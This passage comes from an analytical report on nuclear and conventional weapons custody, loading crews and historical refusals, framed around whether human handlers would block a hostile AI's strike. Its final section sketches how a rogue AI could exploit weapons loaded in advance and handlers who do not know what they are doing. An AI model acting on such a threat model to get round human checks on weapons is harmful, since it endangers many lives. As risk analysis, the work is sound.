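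The custodians may also judge the order on different evidence from the missile unit's. Suppose each group has an even chance of recognising a false order. If they judge independently, a false order will fool both one time in four. If both rely on the same message from the same command system, it might fool both nearly half the time, because whatever fools one group will usually fool the other. Separate custody always adds delay and witnesses, but it adds an independent check only if the custodians have their own way of finding out what is happening.

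Storing warheads separately offers this protection but carries two risks. An enemy who struck first could destroy the stored warheads, or the missiles before anyone had fitted warheads to them. A government that starts fitting warheads during a crisis may also look as if it is about to attack.

Keeping nuclear warheads apart from their launchers doesn't stop a conventional launch either. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all have missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China has about 300 launchers for one such missile, the DF-26, but only about 100 nuclear warheads for them. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), from the Nuclear Notebook series, warns that an opponent could mistake a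 conventional DF-26 launch for a nuclear one and retaliate. A program that launched a conventional missile could therefore help to start a nuclear war without access to a nuclear warhead.

### When civilians held the American bomb

The United States once had a stricter separation than it has now. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the country's nuclear weapons at the start of 1947. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the bombs to the armed forces. Truman refused because he wanted civilians to keep control of them.

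This arrangement was practical because the nuclear core of the early bombs was a separate piece, which a crew put into the bomb shortly before use. The air force could keep and train with the rest of the bomb while the commission held the cores. A bomber that took off without a core could not cause a nuclear explosion, whatever its crew did.

Truman made the first exception in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he had the commission hand over nine bombs to the air force. President Eisenhower later transferred many more, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of the stockpile.

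The military's main argument was speed. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, commanders feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to collect weapons from another agency. The stockpile also grew from about 50 bombs in 1948 to more than 18,000 weapons in 1960, many of them overseas or on ships, where a civilian agency could not easily look after them. The commission appointed military officers as its custodians for some of these weapons. These officers held the weapons on behalf of the civilians but might also receive the order to use them, so there was little real separation between civilian and military custody.

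By the late 1950s, engineers were building weapons with the core sealed inside, so the Atomic Energy Commission no longer had a separate part to hold back. This removed what remained of the practical case for civilian custody. In 1962 the US government decided to put electronic locks on its weapons in Europe, and by 1967 the last finished weapons had passed to the military. The locks took over part of the commission's job, but an official holding a core could also ask why it was needed.

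### How many warheads are ready to launch?

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 2,442 were retired and awaiting dismantlement, and the other 9,745 were in military stockpiles. They count 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads as deployed. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on ballistic missiles on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Launch crews could fire these missiles within minutes of an order, without further work by handlers.

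SIPRI's figures for "deployed" warheads include both those ready to launch and those stored at bases with operational forces, such as bombs at a bomber base. Crews still have to load these bombs onto aircraft. The table separates the two groups, using the notes to SIPRI's estimates.

| State | Military stockpile | On missiles | At air bases, not loaded | In central storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
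| Russia | 4,400 | 1,596 | 200 | 2,604 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,370 | 400 | 1,930 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 0 | 586 |
| France | 290 | 240 | 40 | 10 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 0 | 105 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 0 | 178 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **Total** | **9,745** | **3,372** | **640** | **5,733** |

These figures are all estimates, and some are rough. The head of US Strategic Command, for example, puts Russia's stockpile at about 4,600. The figures in the missile column slightly overstate readiness because they include warheads assigned to submarines in port. Only about 40 of Britain's 120 warheads are at sea at any one time.

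By this count, roughly 35% of the warheads in military stockpiles are on missiles or assigned to them. People would have to load or fit the other 65% before anyone could use them. A hostile program that launched even a few dozen of the ready warheads would still cause a catastrophe, so the need for handlers gives much more protection in a country that stores nearly all its warheads than in one that stores half.

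The estimated number of deployed warheads rose by 100 during 2025. Russia accounted for 78 of these, mainly because of a reassessment of its forces. India accounted for 12 and China for 10.

### Bombers need their load crews back

American bombers stood on nuclear alert for much of the Cold War. The air force has kept their nuclear weapons in storage since 1992, according to *The Aftermath*, a February 2026 analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. About 300 of the weapons (200 cruise missiles and 100 bombs) are at the bomber bases, and about 500 more are in central storage.

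The United States normally has about 50 nuclear bombers available, and the weapons at the bases would give each bomber six. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that crews could load these weapons within days or weeks. Preparing the aircraft and weapons probably takes much of that time, because the lifting itself can be quick. A B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, and crews load most or all of them in clusters rather than one by one. But uncertified people may not load nuclear weapons, even under supervision.

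A hostile program that took over a B-52's electronics on an ordinary day would have no nuclear weapons to release. A four-person load crew and the people who control the weapons store would first have to act on an order that would astonish them in peacetime. This separation of weapons from aircraft is probably the strongest handling barrier in the American nuclear force. It may be spread across more sites, because the B-21 will raise the number of bases for nuclear-capable bombers from three to five.

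Russia keeps about 200 weapons at its two main bases for long-range bombers. Kristensen and Korda found from satellite images that it dispersed many of the aircraft to other airfields during 2025. Presumably not all the weapons moved with them, which would leave some bombers farther from their warheads than before.

### Stored warheads in Russia, Europe and Pakistan

Russia has the largest store of warheads kept apart from their launchers. The 12th Main Directorate, a branch of the defence ministry, stores and maintains nuclear warheads and delivers them to the armed services. It is separate from the navy, the air force and the missile forces, so their commanders have to get warheads from another organisation.

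Separate storage matters most for Russia's roughly 1,794 non-strategic warheads, the shorter-range weapons meant for ships, aircraft, air defences and army missiles. Kristensen and Korda report that all of them are normally in storage, and that the Russian government and Western intelligence agree. A program that took over a Russian army missile battery could therefore fire conventional missiles but not nuclear ones.

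The delay might be short, since some of the stores are near operational bases. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, told a Senate hearing that Russia could take warheads from storage and fit them "very rapidly", according to Breaking Defense (2026). She was arguing for keeping the treaty's limits for another year, which gave her a reason to stress Russian speed, but few people know the subject better. Fast loading would also leave less time to stop a false order.

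Russia has put several kinds of nuclear-capable launcher in Belarus, but their warheads may be kept far away. President Lukashenko claimed in December 2024 that Belarus held dozens of Russian nuclear weapons, but by January 2026 Kristensen and Korda had found no conclusive public evidence of the warheads or of the specialists who would look after them.

#### American bombs for allied aircraft

The United States keeps between 100 and 120 B61-12 nuclear bombs at air bases in European NATO states: Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. Some of these countries provide the aircraft and pilots that would drop the bombs in a war, but the US Air Force keeps custody of the bombs until then.

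An intruder in a Belgian squadron's mission software would therefore not gain a nuclear weapon. American personnel would first have to release a bomb from custody on an American order, and somebody would have to load it. The Americans and the squadron answer to separate governments with their own command systems, so one false message is less likely to convince both. These bombs make up only about 1% of the world's stockpiled warheads. Britain plans to join the arrangement with 12 F-35As from the early 2030s, which would give the Royal Air Force its first nuclear role since 1998.

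#### Pakistan

Less is certain about Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda put its stockpile at about 170 warheads and conclude that it stores all of them apart from their launchers. The Strategic Plans Division, a mostly military body that serves the country's nuclear command authority, oversees the arsenal. Pakistan has not published who physically holds the warheads, how far they are from the missiles or how long it would take to fit them. Outsiders often suppose that Pakistan stores some weapons in parts, which would add an assembly step, but they can't confirm it.

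Storing warheads separately would make some of Pakistan's missiles hard to use. The Nasr has a range of only 70 kilometres and would presumably be used against an advancing army. Its warheads would have to reach the launchers before that army did, so commanders would want them early in a war. Pakistan may therefore keep warheads and missiles apart very reliably in peacetime but stop doing so within days of an invasion.

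### How China moves a warhead

The fullest public account of a separate custody system is *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, a March 2026 study of how China's Rocket Force manages its warheads. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's centre for research on the Chinese military, published the study, and Kristensen and colleagues draw on it in the Notebook.

China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, has nine numbered bases, each of which is a large command rather than a single site. Base 67 manages the central stockpile, where it stores and tests warheads and sends them out. Six other bases command the missile brigades, and each has an "equipment inspection" unit that takes charge of the warheads assigned to brigades in its area. A warhead therefore changes hands when it moves from the central stockpile to a regional base, and again when it moves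 from there to a brigade.

At three new silo fields in China, the missile brigade's own personnel probably fit the warheads on site, while for other brigades the regional base probably does it. Separation is weaker at the silos because, once a warhead arrives, the same brigade fits it and operates the missile. China is also building underground facilities at some of its newer missile sites, and these could hold warheads. Storing warheads next to the silos would leave their custodians in place but remove most of the journey to the missile.

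Base 67 belongs to the same service as the brigades that fire the missiles, and a single Rocket Force commander is above both, so it is not independent in the way the American civilian commission was. The check comes from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which controls the weapons and would have to order their release.

Analysts describe six stages of alert, from everyday readiness to a formal launch order. In the second and third stages, missile bases speed up their preparations and then go to maximum readiness. In the fourth, selected base commanders receive the authority to launch once a formal order arrives. The Notebook does not specify the stage at which crews fit the warheads to the missiles. If they do it early, many missiles could carry warheads for weeks during a long crisis, even though the government had not decided whether to use them.

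### Has China begun to keep warheads on missiles?

Kristensen and Korda estimate that China may have deployed up to 34 of its about 620 warheads, but they say this is very uncertain. The estimate rests partly on American reports that China may put warheads on the missiles of a few mobile units during exercises. American officials have also said privately that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear-armed missiles.

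The July Notebook gives more reasons for doubt. Kristensen and colleagues say that nobody has confirmed the submarine claim. They also think the leadership is unlikely to hand warheads over to the military in normal times because of President Xi's recent purges of senior officers, including Rocket Force leaders dismissed for corruption. They presumably mean handing warheads to the brigades and submarines, since Base 67 is itself a military unit.

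Kristensen and Korda are lead authors on both assessments, so the two are not independent. They differ mostly in emphasis. The SIPRI table has to include a number, and 34 is a cautious one, while the Notebook has room to explain why the true figure might be close to zero. Armed submarines are the most plausible of the possible exceptions, because a crew can't collect its warheads after leaving port.

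China has built about 320 new silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly because nobody has to fuel them first. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of loading on that scale, though they accept that the satellites could have missed it.

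Even if the Pentagon is right, a missile in a silo may have no warhead. The Pentagon also credits China with 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles. Anyone who counts silos as ready weapons therefore assumes that each one holds a missile and that somebody has fitted a warhead to it. Estimates of China's stockpile depend partly on similar guesswork. Kristensen and colleagues reach a total above 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos.

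China's work on early warning is the best reason to expect it to keep more of its warheads mounted on missiles. American officials say that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that a warning can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. An intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour, so China would have perhaps 25 minutes to decide and fire. It could not fetch and fit a hundred warheads in that time, so if it intends to launch on warning, it must have them fitted already.

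In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. It is unclear from the published account whether the battalion's role was nuclear or conventional, so the exercise is poor evidence about nuclear warheads.

China could also combine the two policies by storing warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime and fitting them when a crisis begins. The Notebook points out that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, which would give it time to do this. On that reading, the new silos are compatible with separate custody in peacetime, but that custody would end during a crisis, when mistakes and false orders would be most dangerous.

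### India's canisters and submarines

India's older practice was closer to the early American system than China's is. Analysts have generally said that the civilian atomic energy agency held the nuclear cores, the defence research agency held the other warhead parts, and the armed forces held the missiles. The scholar Ashley Tellis called this a "recessed deterrent" in 2001, according to *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea*, a June 2026 explainer from India's World. India had to assemble a weapon before any launch, which supported its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

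Kristensen and Korda now estimate that India may sometimes deploy about 12 of its 190 warheads on one submarine. A year earlier, they counted none as deployed. They call the new estimate very uncertain, and the Indian government has not confirmed it.

#### What a sealed canister hides

On land, the change began when India started putting some of its missiles in sealed, climate-controlled canisters that also serve as launch tubes. A canister protects the missile and makes it easier to move and quicker to fire. Adding a warhead later is awkward, however, because somebody would have to open the canister.

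The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in 2018 that India's land-based force might no longer keep its warheads apart from its missiles. India's World summarises the evidence, which includes the defence research agency's description of the Agni-V, India's longest-range missile, as able to launch from anywhere at any time, and a video of a 2015 test in which the canister's seal stayed intact until launch. The video shows that a crew can fire the missile without opening the canister, but not whether India puts real warheads into its canisters in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda treat the canisters as a sign of a possible shift but still count every Indian warhead on land as stored.

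A canister also makes separation harder to verify. An inspector can see that a warhead in a storehouse is apart from its missile in a garage, but a sealed canister looks the same from outside with or without a warhead. Even the soldiers who drive the launcher may not know whether it carries one.

#### Why submarines carry mated warheads

A missile submarine is useful because it can hide, which it can't do while returning to port for its warheads. The states that run regular nuclear patrols therefore fit the warheads before the submarine sails. After that, handlers and custodians ashore can no longer withhold the weapons, and the remaining safeguards are the crew, the launch procedures and any locks.

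India could try to keep its submarines' warheads ashore and load them in a crisis. India's World cites the analyst Kunal Singh's argument that this would waste much of the submarines' value. Loading the warheads under pressure would also be difficult, could look like preparation for war, and might tempt an enemy to strike before the boats dispersed. These are good reasons for a navy to mate warheads to missiles before a crisis.

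In 2018, Prime Minister Modi announced the first patrol of INS Arihant, India's first missile submarine. An unnamed former admiral later told an Indian news site that it had carried nuclear-tipped missiles. This is only one source, but it suggests that India may have put warheads on missiles before 2025, perhaps only once.

The number of mated warheads could grow with the fleet. Arihant can carry 12 short-range missiles. India's second submarine has four tubes for a longer-range missile that is still in testing, and the third and fourth have eight each. If all four went to sea fully loaded with one warhead per missile, they would carry 32 warheads, about a sixth of the current stockpile. Some boats would be in port, so the usual number would be lower.

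Chinese and Indian warheads still make up only about 1% of the world's warheads mounted on missiles, but a state's first mounted warhead matters more for the risk of a software-directed strike than its hundredth. If a state keeps all its warheads off its missiles, an intruder in the launch system can't cause a nuclear explosion until many people have done the work of mounting them. Once the state has 12 on a submarine, it has to rely on the crew and the launch safeguards, as the older nuclear powers do.

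### Adding warheads after New START

The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under counting rules that differ from SIPRI's. Both countries have spare warheads in storage and missiles that could carry more warheads than they do. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that soon after the treaty ended, Thomas DiNanno, an American official, said the United States could use this spare capacity if the president ordered it.

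The speed would depend on the launcher. The table gives the estimates of the Federation of American Scientists for American forces.

| Launcher | What could change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | From no loaded nuclear weapons to as many as 800 | Days or weeks for the weapons already at bomber bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more warheads; 800 to 900 with every missile full | Many months |
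| Land-based missiles | From 400 warheads to at most 800 | Slower than submarines; several years to refill 50 empty silos |

Adding warheads to the submarine fleet takes months because each submarine has to return to port before people can open its missiles and load them, and the navy can't bring every submarine in at once. The navy also has a reason not to fill every missile, since launching one with eight warheads uses all eight, which leaves the government with fewer options for a small strike.

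Adding warheads to the land-based Minuteman III would take the most work. Each of the 400 missiles carries one warhead, and about half could carry three. Crews would have to visit each silo, and some missiles would first need new equipment to hold and release several warheads, according to TWZ's *What the sunset of key U.S.-Russia nuclear deal could mean*. The time and cost are uncertain. Assuming, as a guess, that crews could refit three missiles a week, 200 missiles would take about 15 months.

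*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimates that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The two estimates are consistent if bombers provide most of the early increase. The Federation of American Scientists expects Russia to face similar constraints and estimates that it could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The federation considers a full build-up by either side highly unlikely.

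Politics may still slow the process. *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit* (Cook, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the White House said President Trump's meeting with the Russian and Chinese leaders would touch on nuclear limits.

A hostile program could not carry out a build-up like this by itself, because the work would take thousands of skilled hours on real warheads, under orders that many people would see. But if a government orders the work for its own reasons, the handlers will have finished long before any false launch command arrives. A Minuteman with three warheads needs the same launch command as a Minuteman with one, but can destroy three targets.

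## Do the people who hold and load weapons check what they are asked to do?

Custodians and load crews can act as a check only if they know, or at least suspect, that an order is wrong. They also need a way to confirm the suspicion without going through whoever sent the order, the authority to stop work, and the willingness to use that authority while a supervisor waits and an aircraft is due to leave.

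As an illustration, if each of these four conditions held half the time, independently of the others, one handler would stop one wrong order in 16. Ten handlers judging separately would together stop nearly half. But handlers usually share a schedule and a supervisor, so the same false order will probably fool them all.

Load crews work from plans produced in software and seldom know the target, so they can check that the bombs match the plan but not whether the plan fits the purpose of the mission. A loader who notices something odd will ask a supervisor or the control office, and they will probably look at the same plan.

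Handlers have a lot of authority to stop unsafe work but very little to question a mission. American military law presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, and an order to load two bombs on a jet is not plainly criminal. A loader who refuses such an order on a hunch therefore risks a court martial. Asking a question is much safer, and a question that delays the work by half an hour might be enough if somebody else uses the time to investigate.

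### Six nuclear warheads fly to Louisiana

The best-documented test of these conditions was accidental. In 2007 the US Air Force was retiring a type of nuclear cruise missile. Technicians at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota removed the warheads, and B-52 bombers flew the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. On 30 August, six of the 12 missiles on one flight still had their nuclear warheads. Nobody noticed the warheads were missing for more than 36 hours, according to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the case.

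The mistake began when staff at Minot decided to replace one of the scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiring, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). Technicians removed the warheads from the replacement, but the documents that the handlers used every day still listed the original pylon, which still had its warheads.

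Raaberg reports in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, the Air Force's own inquiry, that the munitions squadron printed a formal weekly schedule but everyone from the commander down ignored it. Supervisors relied instead on slides maintained by a very junior airman, and they came to planning meetings with blank notebooks. Raaberg's account of the formal schedule is not quite consistent. According to one passage, it listed the right pylon, but according to another, the wrong one was on a schedule that the wing commander approved. In either case, the crew that fetched the live missiles believed it was doing a scheduled job.

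Several people should still have caught the error. The table combines the two investigations.

| Who | What the check should have caught | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the store | A warhead in any missile there, before other work began | The store was open for 22 minutes, when a full check takes about 45 |
| Tow drivers | A warhead on the pylon they were about to move | Neither driver checked |
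| Munitions control | A pylon whose recorded status didn't match the job | The controller approved the move without looking up the record |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | A warhead in the load on arrival | Accepted the load without the required check |
| Load crew | A missile that wasn't in its safe setting | Did this check, but had no instruction to look for warheads |
| The bomber's radar navigator | A warhead in any of the 12 missiles | Checked one missile, on the pylon without warheads |
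| Convoy crew at Barksdale | A warhead, before moving the missiles into storage | Found the warheads |

The missiles had been at Barksdale for nine hours when that last crew arrived, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The crew found the warheads by following the ordinary procedure.

If four crews each missed a warhead one time in ten, independently of one another, all four would miss it only once in 10,000 movements. At Minot the mistakes were closely related, because everyone believed the missiles were harmless. The Defense Science Board found that crews had also got into the habit of hitching up the trailer before the first inspection was finished, to save time. The only outward sign that a pylon was safe to ship was a sheet of paper taped to it. The live pylon had no sheet, and nobody on the team mentioned that it was missing.

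One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, did object. She told the deputy head of the handling section by phone that the pylon had never been through her shop, where her staff would have prepared it. He checked one schedule and couldn't find the pylon. The tow team told him he had the wrong schedule. Another schedule and a whiteboard both listed it, so he let the move continue and never called her back. But someone had copied the whiteboard list from notes taken at a meeting that used the faulty slides, so it repeated the original mistake and was not independent confirmation. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if the deputy had told her what he'd found.

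The bay chief knew about the error from her own work, which the schedule could not affect. Her colleague had the authority to stop the move and asked for a second opinion, but the people he asked relied on the same bad information. The squadron's tracking software correctly showed that the pylon carried nuclear warheads, but the controller testified that nobody had trained him to check it before a move, and his supervisor agreed. The people involved put too much trust in the document they were used to, not in a computer, and the accurate database did not help because nobody opened it.

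One person had spoken up, but Raaberg agreed at the hearing that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do.

According to Raaberg, the B-52's crew could not have launched or armed the missiles, though it could have dropped them in an emergency. The safeguards on launch therefore still worked after those on handling had failed. Even so, the case is a reason to doubt that loaders of conventional bombs will catch a wrong order. The handlers at Minot had strict instructions to check, and they could have seen the payload by shining a torch through a small window in each missile. Loaders of conventional bombs cannot make a similar check, because nothing on the bomb shows that its target is wrong.

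### What changed afterwards

The Air Force temporarily withdrew the nuclear certification of 90 people, removed seven leaders from their posts and counted every nuclear weapon in its custody. Thirteen people faced action under military law. Three reviews made a total of 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out almost a quarter of them by the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in February 2008.

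The Defense Science Board's most relevant recommendation was that each crew should again sign for bomber weapons by serial number when taking them over. This practice had lapsed, although crews still followed it for the warheads of land-based missiles. The Air Force also banned storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together and required the wing commander to approve any movement of nuclear weapons out of storage. The commander's approval is the change most likely to help against a wrong order, since a wing commander may know whether there is any reason to move a warhead. Most of the other changes help handlers identify a weapon but don't lead them to ask why somebody wants it.

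The bomb wing at Minot took a year to recover. It failed a preliminary inspection in December 2007 and the security part of a full one in May 2008, and did not pass until August. The problem wasn't confined to one base. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report* cites a 2006 incident in which parts of intercontinental missiles went to Taiwan by mistake. A review summarised in the US Air Force's *Air Force conducts nuclear policy and procedures review* called the service's nuclear safety and security sound, but found that attention to the nuclear mission had declined since the Cold War. The two incidents make the finding of declining attention easier to accept than the finding that safety and security were sound.

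### Receipts and inventories for ordinary munitions

Armed forces control conventional munitions with a lighter version of the same methods. A named person is accountable for each store and records its contents. Whoever takes munitions out signs a receipt, and staff count the stock regularly and investigate any difference. The strictest rules cover weapons that a thief could carry away and use, especially shoulder-fired missiles. Armed forces commonly track these by serial number and let nobody into the store alone. Where the design allows it, they also keep the missile apart from the reusable part that fires it.

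These rules are meant to prevent theft and loss, and they do much less to stop a wrong order from being carried out. A rule requiring two people protects against one dishonest person, but an order that looks genuine will convince both. An inventory will show that a missile is missing, but if it was issued against a signed receipt, the records will still match the stock. Storing missile parts separately slows everyone down, including people with a false order, though the same staff can usually issue both parts.

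Audits suggest that the records are imperfect even for their main purpose. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned that the services' handheld missiles were vulnerable to theft and undetected loss. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that hundreds of pounds of plastic explosives and at least hundreds of armour-piercing grenades had been lost by or stolen from American forces over about ten years. Insiders were behind some of the thefts, and some troops had falsified records to hide them.

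Incomplete records do not always mean that weapons are missing. The Pentagon's inspector general found in January 2024 that serial-number inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment that the United States had sent to Ukraine, but the auditors did not examine whether any of it had been lost. Losses of munitions are small compared with a large army's stocks. They matter here mainly because they show that handlers can remove munitions without anyone noticing for a long time, so the records are weak evidence of what handlers are doing.

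### When dockworkers refuse

Civilian transport workers have quite often refused to move weapons after learning what they were for. In May 1920, London dockers stopped loading guns, aircraft and ammunition onto a steamer, the Jolly George, when they found out that Poland would use them against Soviet Russia. The owners agreed to take the weapons off and carry only general cargo, and work resumed, according to the Waikato Times' *Munitions for Poland* (1920). *Form your Councils of Action!*, a University of Warwick guide to archives on the period, records that the railwaymen's union then pledged not to handle such material either. The pledge made it harder to send the arms through another British port, but Poland had other suppliers, above all France, and won the decisive battle that August.

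In 1920, Irish railway workers took up the idea and refused for seven months to carry British troops or munitions. Ó Drisceoil's *The Railway Workers' Munitions Strike of 1920* quotes the British commander in Ireland calling the strike "a serious set-back to military actions". The railway companies dismissed up to 1,000 workers, and many lines closed. The unions gave up in December, when the government threatened to shut the whole network and dismiss several thousand more. By then, soldiers were unloading ships themselves and moving supplies by lorry. The strike made the army's work slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

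Workers who are willing and able to refuse a cargo can also be wrong about what it is. In September 1920, dockers at Bootle, near Liverpool, held up a ship over some machines labelled for Danzig, the port that served Poland. *Docker's Bad Guess* (1920), in the Auckland Star, reported that the machines were for fumigation, to kill vermin and prevent typhoid.

#### The ship that went home

The clearest success came in 2008, when South African dockworkers refused to unload weapons from a Chinese ship, the An Yue Jiang, that had arrived off Durban. The weapons were for Zimbabwe, whose government was attacking its opponents after a disputed election. Human Rights Watch's *China recall arms shipment headed Zimbabwe* (2008) lists 3 million rifle rounds, 1,500 rocket-propelled grenades and some 3,000 mortar rounds. A South African court barred transport of the weapons across the country. South Africa's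 Mail & Guardian reported that the ship left when news of the court order reached it, and that unions in Mozambique, Angola and Namibia promised to refuse the cargo as well.

Rumours spread that the weapons had come ashore elsewhere. A union coordinator denied this in the South African Labour Bulletin's *What happens in Zimbabwe affects us* (2008), saying that the ship had unloaded only building materials. The ship returned to China with the arms still on board. Zimbabwe has no coast, so dockworkers and courts in neighbouring countries could together block most of the practical routes into it.

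#### Europe since 2019

Recent European cases have had more mixed results. In May 2019, legal action and public pressure kept a Saudi ship, the Bahri Yanbu, from collecting French weapons at Le Havre. Workers in Genoa then refused to load generators onto it (Barry, *Italian unions refuse to load Saudi ship carrying weapons to Yemen*, 2019). Another ship of the same line changed course from Genoa to Marseille, where Amnesty International feared it would pick up French munitions (*France authorities must stop arms-laden ship of shame bound for Saudi Arabia*, 2019).

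Since 2024, most refusals have concerned Israel's war in Gaza. In October 2024, Greek dockworkers at Piraeus blocked a container with 21 tons of ammunition, according to Marine Link's *Greek Dockworkers Halt Ammunition Cargo Bound for Israel* (2024). In June 2025, French dockworkers near Marseille refused to load crates of links for machine-gun ammunition, and the ship sailed without them. The news outlet Shomrim reports that the crates apparently went back to the manufacturer. Two similar consignments had reportedly left the same port that spring, before the workers knew about them.

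About a month later, steel meant for military use travelled from Piraeus to Genoa after Greek workers refused it. Their unions warned the Italians, who refused it too, and the containers went back to the Far East. This account comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2025), which supports the workers. Shipping companies may also change their plans to avoid trouble. International Viewpoint's *French Dockers Block Weapons to Israel* says that Maersk quietly dropped Marseille from its route to Haifa after a dispute there, even though workers had inspected the suspect containers and found no weapons. The Maritime Executive's *Dockworkers Disrupt Ports in Italy Protesting Alleged Arms Shipments* (2026) reports that some ships waited offshore or diverted during a 24-hour strike at Italian ports in February 2026.

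Dockworkers who refuse can still lose their jobs. Labor Notes' *European Dockworkers Refuse to Load Weapons Aimed at Palestine* mentions a Swedish dockworker who lost his after a six-day boycott of military cargo. But dockworkers have advantages that a load crew on a flightline lacks. Journalists, campaigners and foreign unions tell them what is in the containers, a union supports them, and they have days to decide. However, they work far from the fighting. A container stopped in port may hold ammunition that nobody would have fired for months, and stopping it does not affect weapons an army has already loaded.

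### Refusals in uniform

Refusals by military handlers seem to be much rarer, though armed forces have reasons not to publicise them. The best-known followed an explosion in July 1944 at Port Chicago, a naval ammunition depot in California, that killed 320 people, most of them Black sailors who loaded ships there. About three weeks later, the Navy ordered survivors to resume loading at another base, and 258 refused. An admiral reminded them that mutiny in wartime could carry the death penalty, and all but 50 then said they would obey. A court martial convicted the 50 of mutiny. The Navy exonerated the men only in 2024.

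The sailors objected to the danger of the work, not to what the ammunition was for, so the case offers little evidence about whether handlers would recognise a wrong order. It offers more evidence about whether they would be willing to refuse one. Even men who had just seen hundreds of colleagues die mostly gave way when an officer threatened them, and ammunition shipments to the Pacific continued.

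Objections to the war itself have had even less effect. In April 1972, seven sailors jumped off the American ammunition ship USS Nitro as it left New Jersey for Vietnam, but the ship continued without them.

### Obedience in experiments

Laboratory studies help explain why refusals are rare. In an experiment published in 1963, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men at Yale University to give a stranger stronger and stronger electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, but 26 of the 40 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Later researchers found that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

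Milgram's variations are more useful here than his original experiment. In one, the participant did a supporting task while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. That is close to the position of a loader, who prepares a weapon for another person to fire. In another, two supposed colleagues refused to go on, and only four of 40 participants continued to the last switch. Obedience also fell, to about a fifth of participants, when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. The telephone result is mildly encouraging, since an order on a screen also comes without an officer present, but on a flightline a supervisor who believes the order will usually be there to repeat it.

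People also defer to machines. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had 80 students monitor a simulated flight, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3%. Those with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. In a 2016 study at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a robot led 26 people to a room, and smoke then filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just watched it get lost.

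Munitions crews, unlike students and volunteers, have checklists and spend years learning to use them. But trained professionals make similar mistakes. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 hospital nurses and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the label of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to do it before an observer stopped them. In a similar 1977 study, nurses knew the drug well and could talk to colleagues, and only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose.

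Both samples are small, and the studies differed in other ways too. Still, the second group of nurses, like the bay chief at Minot and unlike most load crews, knew enough to see for themselves that the instruction was wrong. They also had someone to ask who hadn't received the same call.

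## Could a hostile AI strike without the help of handlers?

A hostile AI, for this purpose, is a program that tries to use weapons against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The argument that handlers would stop it runs like this:

1. A strike needs physical preparation.
2. People do that preparation.
3. People would not do it for a hostile AI.
4. So a hostile AI cannot strike.

Each premise is close to true, but the argument leaves out when people do the work and what they believe while doing it.

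Every strike needs physical preparation, but people may have finished it long before the AI gives a command. Sailors who load a destroyer's launch cells in March have already done the work for a launch in September, whether a person or an AI orders it.

People also still do most of the preparation. Autoloaders now handle the last few movements of gun ammunition. But machines do not do all the work from the storehouse to the launcher for any of the weapons described so far, though that could change.

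The claim that people would not help is the weakest of the three, because it holds only for people who know what they are helping. Most loaders would surely refuse an AI that had announced a plan to attack their own country, but the AI would have no reason to announce it. The crews who flew six nuclear warheads out of Minot did not know they were carrying them. A few people might also help knowingly.

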